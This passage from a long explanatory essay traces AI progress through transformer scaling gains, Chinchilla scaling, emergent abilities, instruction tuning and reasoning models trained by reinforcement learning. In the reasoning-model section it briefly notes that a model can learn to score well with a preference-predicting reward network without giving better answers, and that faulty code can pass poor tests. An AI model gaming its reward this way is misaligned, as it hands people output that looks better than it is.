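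Gundlach and colleagues fit a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern transformer. These values make (a/b)^(1/β) about 0.00024 and the exponent of C about 0.28. An LSTM trained with 10^18 operations reaches a loss of 2.47 above the irreducible part. The formula gives a gain of about 26, so a transformer reaches the same loss with 3.9 × 10^16 operations.

| LSTM's compute | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
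|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 339 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 3.6. The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond the experiments and hold only if the lines stay straight. If the lines are extended toward less compute, they would cross at around 10^13 operations, and below that the LSTM would be the better choice. Someone who compared the designs only in very small runs could have dismissed the transformer.

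The gain is larger if one measures how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer with a given budget. To match a transformer trained with 10^18 operations, an LSTM would need about 91 times as much compute, because it starts behind and improves more slowly as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for 2023 match their fits only if one measures the gain this way.

Suppose a company switches to transformers once and then changes only its budget, which grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. By the formula above, the gain over an LSTM rises by a factor of 4.1^0.28, or 1.48, every year. Gundlach and colleagues count from the transformer's budget and get growth of about 63% a year. An analyst who compares each new model with an LSTM would therefore report rapid progress in algorithms, although the company still uses its first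 transformer design and the gain over that design stays at exactly 1.

### Chinchilla scaling, and what 22,000 times means

A correction to how developers divided their compute also became more valuable with scale. Training a transformer takes roughly 6ND of compute, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Under their rule, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the model about 29 times larger and the training text 3.5 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, which means roughly tenfold each for the same increase. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error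 partly to the small size of his models and to leaving some of their weights out of the count.

Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that the correction saves. It gives a factor of about 1.1 at 10^18 operations, 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suggests that the error lasted two years because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The formula assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

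Ho and colleagues had measured progress in algorithms over the same period without separating these effects. They fitted an equation in which loss depends on model size and the amount of training text, with an added term that makes both more effective each year. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, a figure that later papers often quote as the gain since 2012. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and noted that no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times. They estimated that the transformer itself accounted for a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

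In the equation, any improvement that model size and data do not explain counts as progress over time, so a gain from scale can be mistaken for a gain from new ideas. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the effect of scale changes over time. These predicted new data almost as well, so the researchers could not tell from their data which description was right.

Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the total from their own results, at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. They attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer under Kaplan's rule, 3.7 to Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6 to everything else they included, for a product of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by their logarithms. The transformer then accounts for 72%, or 88% together with Chinchilla scaling, the other scale-dependent change. Their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor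 of 6.5, and they suggest better data, missing inventions or errors in the exponents as possible reasons.

The total is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers at least four more orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for most of the gain throughout that range.

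### Other explanations for the 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues' equation also assumes that all developers in a given year had equally good methods. Companies with the best methods may also have had the most compute, which would make it hard to separate the two effects. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues found. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI article by one of the study's authors, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several times a year once later training stages are included, though he attributes much of this to data and scale.

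Better training data is the other main candidate. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that developers mostly scaled up models and data between 2022 and 2024, and that larger changes to architectures and optimisers returned only afterwards. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the resulting models from scratch, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both at once gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain that would result if the separate gains multiplied.

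These experiments used larger budgets than Gundlach and colleagues' but were still tiny compared with a commercial training run. Patel and Han point out that careful filtering may help small models most, because large ones can also learn from poorer text. They started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their result limits how much later design changes can have contributed at small scale but does not measure the effect of switching from LSTMs to transformers.

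Byrnes concludes that the transformer was an important invention, and that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 amount to perhaps a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes data, support for longer texts and new kinds of training, which he also considers important. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his view was possible and did not measure them. His case against the 22,000-fold estimate also rests on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so it adds little independent evidence.

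Together, the criticisms make it unlikely that the 22,000-fold figure reflects a steady stream of new algorithms. A developer with a 2023 budget may still have needed 22,000 times less compute than with an LSTM, or 2,200 times less. Most of that saving would have come from spending more on training one 2017 invention, the transformer.

### Many small changes in the nanoGPT speedrun

Small changes can add up to a large gain when the scale stays the same. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. METR (2026) found that they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. Each record was on average just over 4% faster than the one before. Progress was uneven. The time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in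 3 months*, and then began to fall again. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7, which brings the total speedup to a factor of 35.

METR sorted the 77 records by how original they were. Techniques that contestants copied directly from elsewhere gave a factor of 6.7, those they adapted gave 3.0, and those they invented for the contest gave 1.6. One of the inventions, an optimiser called Muon, was later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Simple or moderately difficult changes, such as switching to a newer software library or adjusting a setting, account for a factor of 21 out of the 31. Most of the saved time probably reflects fewer operations, not just better use of the chips. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that time and operations fell together, although its figures are estimates that AI models made from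 the contest's records.

The contest overstates how fast the whole field was moving, because many early records only caught up with published research. METR cites two analyses that start from the original GPT-2 of 2019, and both find that the operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57 and well below the nearly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gains that appear only in larger runs could explain the difference, and they would not show up in a contest with a small model and a fixed target.

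## Larger models and sudden abilities, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI built GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the transformer, and their published designs differ little, but their size and training compute grew enormously. On some tasks, the larger models did well where every smaller one had done no better than guessing. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether such abilities arrive suddenly. Much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests, but some remains when the scoring is improved, and nobody can reliably predict where it will appear.

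### The same design at a larger scale

The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, and training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Its developers kept GPT-2's architecture, except that in every other layer each token could draw on only some of the earlier tokens.

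OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token and then trained further on human feedback. It withheld the number of weights, the data, the details of the architecture and the training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly 70 times GPT-3's. The design clearly changed little from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but without the architecture details, it is partly an assumption that it also changed little for GPT-4.

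### Abilities that only the larger models had

GPT-3 made few-shot prompting popular. The user writes a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights. Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which this worked only for large models. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores on these tasks stay near random guessing up to some scale and then climb well above it. Their examples include models from Google (PaLM) and DeepMind (Gopher).

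| Ability | Model | Weights | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

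The last row shows that a model's failure on a task doesn't necessarily mean a new design is needed. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the word-meaning test. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word. PaLM later passed the test with the same one-directional design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

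The sizes in the table are not fixed thresholds. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while two larger models, GPT-3 and a Google model with 137 billion weights, had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and design details as possible reasons. The charts also have few points. The largest GPT-3 model used 13 times as much compute as the next largest, so a steady climb between them would look like a jump.

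### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chances of getting each token right multiply, as with the steps in METR's tasks. Raising accuracy per token from 80% to 95% then raises the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%.

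The loss can fall smoothly throughout. A model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−loss), so its chance of getting ten tokens in a row right is about e^(−10 × loss). The table shows an invented family of models whose loss on the answer halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Each token right | All ten right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
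| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right. On a test with 200 questions it would almost certainly score zero, so it would seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and its later versions, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, scores improved steadily instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at the cases Wei lists in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. More than 92% of those from BIG-Bench appeared under one of two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, both of which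 give full credit or none.

That percentage alone is weak evidence, because these are also very common ways to score a test. In a more direct check, the team took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice scores and rescored the same outputs by the probability the model gave each option, and the jumps disappeared. The team claims that some reported emergent abilities were artifacts of the analysis, not that language models cannot have any.

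Strict scoring is often the right choice, however. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a user who needs correct sums goes from having no useful tool to having one over a fairly narrow range of model sizes. The objection shows that a forecaster can sometimes predict such a change by using a finer measure than the final score.

### Thresholds that remain under finer scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two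 of mathematical word problems. On these, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

The threshold remained when the team rescored the two exam benchmarks by the probability the model gave to the correct option. A second smooth measure, the Brier score, began to improve before the threshold, though Du and colleagues argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so the trend changed slope but did not jump in level. The threshold value of 2.2 applies only to their data and their way of splitting text into tokens.

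Much smaller models show a similar pattern. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of different sizes learned to recall and continue sequences at nearly the same loss, though the smallest was a partial exception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

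### Small jumps under a smooth curve

If some abilities do appear abruptly, it may seem odd that average loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently needed skills first. Let the kth most common skill matter for a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model with the first n skills then has

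loss = floor + constant × n^(−α)

The excess loss comes from all the skills after the nth, and their shares add up to roughly n^(−α) times a constant. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to model size, so loss follows a power law in size.

With α at 1, for example, a model that has 10 skills lacks the one it needs for 5.8% of its predictions, and a model that has 100 skills lacks it for 0.6%. The model gains the 101st skill all at once, but that improves only 0.006% of its predictions, too few to notice on a chart of average loss.

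Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen in an artificial problem made of 500 small tasks, some far more common than others. Networks learned each task suddenly, at its own scale, while the average loss fell along a power law. On real text, in a family of open language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The team's explanation is that predicting most tokens depends on several skills.

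Gradual learning would explain that too. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar division of text into subtasks, but in its theory networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original model predicts well how loss falls with the number of weights but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. Researchers still use the original model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to derive a scaling law for training on limited text. The original model shows that total loss can fall smoothly even if networks learn each subtask abruptly, but it doesn't establish that language models learn this way.

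Some abrupt changes happen during a single training run. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and predict the same continuation. In one set of models that Barez and colleagues describe, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The models became much better at using long contexts in the same period, but the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

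### Instruction tuning and ChatGPT

A pretrained model continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on tasks phrased as instructions. At first this too seemed to work only at large scale. Wei and colleagues report that it worsened the performance of models with 8 billion weights or fewer but improved that of a model with 68 billion. Another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-weight model with a different transformer layout.

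OpenAI's InstructGPT, from early 2022, further reduced the model size needed for good answers. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. For the full-size version, training on the example answers and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

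ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI said it had taken a model that finished pretraining early that year and trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. People reacted more strongly than such a small technical change would suggest. According to *Emergence* (2025), language models suddenly seemed to have capabilities "that some people thought were a decade away or even not possible".

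Developers had been able to pay for access to similar models for months before ChatGPT offered one for free, and using it required no skill at writing prompts. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests by Lu and colleagues on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two. People who typed a plain question into an untuned model would have seen little of what it could do. As with Google's switch to neural translation, the public received several earlier advances in one product, and much of the jump they saw was in access and ease of use.

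### From predicting loss to predicting abilities

Average loss is the easiest of these quantities to forecast. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. On another task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. These results were reported by OpenAI itself, which also chose the measures it predicted successfully.

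Outsiders can also forecast loss if they take enough care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million weights. No law was visible when they tried 4 training configurations at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

Predicting performance on a particular task from loss is much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found a smooth, predictable relation to loss in 18 (39%). Only some of the other 28 showed a sudden rise. Others were noisy, got worse with scale, or had no clear trend. Results also depended on the set-up. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell with scale in one research project but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

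One method does give some warning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) shows that training models on examples of a task lets weaker models succeed at it, and that more examples let still weaker models succeed. Researchers can measure this shift to estimate how capable a model must be to succeed without such training. Barez and colleagues say the method can predict abilities in models with up to four times the compute of those tested, about one year of growth at the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models.

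Other warning signs come from inside the network, but researchers have nearly always identified them after the ability appeared, then traced them back through saved copies of the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to have made advance forecasts for individual training runs, with a blind test registered beforehand. Barez and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, though settling the matter would require forecasts for the largest models.

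The smooth fall in loss is therefore more useful for predicting when other models will catch up than for predicting which abilities the leading model will gain next. Once one model has an ability at a given loss, others trained on the same data should have it at about the same loss, and a developer can estimate the compute needed to get there. It is harder to predict when an ability will first appear. In 2020, a forecaster with GPT-3's scaling curve could have estimated the loss of a similar model with eight times the compute, but could not have told from the curve that such a model would pass the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed.

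## Reasoning models, from o1 onwards

The next large gain after GPT-4 came from post-training rather than a bigger network. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI probably started from GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, or a similar model. Scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply, and the best models have since improved about twice as fast as before. But the faster progress seems to have begun some months before o1, so it is hard to say how much of it the new training caused.

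### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Training starts from a pretrained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check. For each problem, the model writes several attempts, each with its working and a final answer. A checker marks only the final answer. In mathematics it compares the answer with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code against tests. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

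The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses a version that compares attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The advantage sets the direction and strength of the shift. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt scores the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves, and have to find harder ones as it improves.

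Habits that lead to right answers more often than wrong ones, such as checking a result by a second method or giving up on an approach that isn't working, become more common during training, so nobody has to tell the model how to reason. Writing out more reasoning also lets the model do more computation. A transformer does roughly the same amount for every token it writes, so a model that writes 5,000 tokens before answering does about a hundred times as much as one that writes 50. The computation a model does while answering is called test-time compute.

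InstructGPT had also used reinforcement learning, but its rewards came from a second network that predicted human preferences. A model can learn to score well with such a network without giving better answers, so the training is useful only up to a point. Rewards based on checking against a known answer are harder to exploit, although a faulty program can still pass if the tests are poor.

### From chain-of-thought prompting to DeepSeek-R1

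The techniques behind o1 were all two or three years old when it appeared. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier, a second network that estimated whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. When a model with 6 billion weights wrote many solutions and the verifier chose one, the pair did slightly better than a model with 175 billion weights that answered only once. In 2022, researchers at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in a prompt include the intermediate steps. Given such prompts, PaLM wrote out its own steps, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57% without any change to its weights. The same year, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write working for many problems, kept the working that reached the right answer, and trained the model on it.

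OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. It published few details of the training, but one chart showed accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning. A second chart showed the same pattern for test-time compute.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on how it was made. The team first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning, which raised its accuracy on AIME from 16% to 71%. For R1, they added some written examples, partly to make its reasoning readable.

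The new stage was cheap. Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning cost around $1 million and that the model generated some 2 trillion tokens in the process. It puts the compute at about 6 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3, the model R1 started from.

Comparing R1 with V3 gives a rough idea of how much reasoning training helped. On the ECI, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning training take about a year to gain 6.6 points. The difference may understate the effect, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. The gain was much smaller on METR's tasks, which involve acting over many steps. The time horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 minutes for R1, a little over half a doubling.

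Reasoning models changed the design far less than transformers did when they replaced LSTMs. Developers kept the network and the pretraining, and added a training stage that a competitor could reproduce within about four months.

### How much pretraining the new stage was worth

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models by asking how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about ninefold. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the total compute.

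They repeated this for two mathematics benchmarks and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

Such a wide range is unsurprising, because the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. Suppose the ordinary model scores 50% and the reasoning model 73%. If ten times the pretraining compute would also raise the ordinary model to 73%, the gain is 10. If it would raise the ordinary model only to 62%, matching the reasoning model would take 100 times the compute, so the gain is 100. Epoch AI had few models from which to estimate the slope. Pretraining methods were also improving at the time, so part of the apparent effect of compute came from better methods. That would make the estimated gain too low.

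The paired models may also differ in more than their reasoning training. OpenAI may have built o3, the successor to o1, on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include other changes from 3.5. The training data for some models may have included the test questions.

Epoch AI could separate the effects of training and test-time compute for the Claude pair, because users can switch off 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 means a factor of roughly 3 from each. A developer pays for training once, but extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which someone has to pay for with every question.

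Epoch AI suggests that the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's. This is true if the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as Ho and colleagues estimated, but not if the factor was several hundred, as Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2023 levels of compute. The comparison also mixes two measures, since the transformer estimates are based on prediction error and Epoch AI's estimate is based on benchmark scores.

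Reasoning models improved on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, usually by more than five percentage points, and showed no gain on about a tenth of them. They did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. One explanation for the fiction result is that a computer can't easily mark a story, so developers had less to train on. Ease of marking doesn't explain every result, though, because several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests open-ended and creative answers. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training but probably used more compute.

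### One trend or two

A gain of 10 measured between pairs of models doesn't show whether the rate of progress changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The simplest was a straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another used one line for reasoning models and a separate line for all others.

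The researchers fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date and measured how badly it predicted the next six months. They moved the date forward and repeated the test. On the first three measures, the pair of lines predicted best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and climbed two to three times as fast, so by this test there was both a level jump and a slope change. But several smoothly accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break at one particular model.

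On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect most changes in slope. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so they can't show whether progress sped up elsewhere.

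Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison with data up to September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, and the best other models 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the fitted line was at 137.3 for reasoning models and 132.6 for the others. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The difference in slope soon outweighed the jump, adding nearly 14 points to the gap by June 2026, assuming that models without reasoning training would have stayed on their old trend. No data can confirm that assumption, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

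### A speed-up that began before o1

A different fit to the ECI dates the acceleration to before o1-preview. Epoch AI fitted a line that could bend once but not jump, and tried 5,000 dates for the bend. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which is still before o1-preview.

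The timing of the acceleration is less clear in METR's series. Epoch AI dates it to October 2024, just after o1-preview, with progress 40% faster afterwards. Other fits to METR's data put it in the spring of 2024 or slightly earlier.

METR publishes doubling times for different periods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the figures with a larger set of tasks.

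| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times are shorter for more recent periods with either set of tasks, but the difference is larger with the new set. The new tasks lowered the estimate of GPT-4's time horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepens the line between them although neither model changed. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent time horizons by up to a fifth, but the correction barely changed the trend. *The Task Horizon*, Poleg's dashboard based on METR's results, lists doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

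The fitting method may explain the early bend in the ECI. If scores jump in September 2024 and then rise faster, a fitted line that isn't allowed to jump has to steepen before then. In Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the reasoning line rises by 14.2 points a year and the other by 6.4, and the two are 4.7 points apart at o1-preview. Extended backwards, they meet about seven months earlier, in early February 2024. A real break in September could therefore appear in such a fit as a bend in the spring.

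But progress also sped up among models without reasoning training. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and eleven months later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5. Over the next year, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The single slope of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, and the flat year may partly reflect how far GPT-4 was ahead of its competitors. But the 11-point rise is close to the yearly rate of the reasoning models, and reasoning training can't have caused it because these models had none.

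Another explanation is that developers were already using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they trained models to write out long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit this explanation. It was not a reasoning model, but on METR's original tasks its June 2024 version had a time horizon of 19 minutes and its October version 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview. Developers may also have been selecting better training data, particularly for programming. A third possibility is that the mix of benchmarks changed in 2024, as Lewis argued when discussing the agreement between the two series.

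In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI says that "reasoning" is only a convenient label, because developers increased reinforcement learning, test-time compute and written reasoning over the same few months. This account also seems to fit the dates best. A broader change in post-training was probably under way by mid-2024, before the release of o1, its clearest product.

### Successive S-curves

A new training method can also make progress look steadier than it is. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's exponential trend could consist of two technologies, each with its own limit:

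time horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Here "base" stands for what pretraining and ordinary post-training provide. Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at first, slowing after an inflection point, and then leveling off. The total is the product of the two, so it can keep growing if reasoning starts to rise just as the base flattens. The table shows an invented case in which the base reaches its inflection point in year 3 and reasoning in year 6.

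| Year | Base | Multiplier from reasoning | Capability | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1.05 | 19 | × 4.0 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.2 | 61 | × 3.2 |
| 4 | 82 | 1.9 | 159 | × 2.6 |
| 5 | 95 | 4.6 | 443 | × 2.8 |
| 6 | 99 | 11 | 1,088 | × 2.5 |
| 7 | 99.8 | 17 | 1,731 | × 1.6 |
| 8 | 99.9 | 20 | 2,004 | × 1.2 |

From year 3 to year 6, capability grows about 2.6-fold a year, and someone who saw only those results would fit an exponential to them. But the base has almost stopped improving by year 5, and two years later capability growth is nearly over unless a third technology arrives.

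Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a plain product of evenly spaced S-curves. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more slowly between the first and the last, and levels off afterwards. The growth rate of the standard S-curve σ(x), meaning the rate at which its logarithm rises, is 1 − σ(x), which is close to 1 long before the inflection point, one half at it, and close to 0 long after. In a product these rates add up, so the total growth rate is roughly the number of curves that have not yet flattened, and it can only fall. METR's doubling time has shortened, so the plain product can't describe the data. The fitted version can, because the "1 +" in its equation lets reasoning contribute almost nothing until it starts to grow quickly.

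When Ge and colleagues fitted that version to METR's results, the inflection point came in November 2024 for the base and in June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They present this as a plausible alternative and not as a forecast. Their model has more parameters than METR's, and they had no later data to test it on.

They also fitted a single S-curve, which can be tested. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025. Such a curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, was 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4's, in July, was 109 minutes. The curve's value at the inflection point must therefore have been near 100 minutes, and its ceiling near 200.

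Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that, at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. METR published the figure in December 2025, but the data in Ge and colleagues' February 2026 paper end with a model released five days before Opus 4.5. This one result isn't decisive, since its 95% interval starts at 110 minutes.

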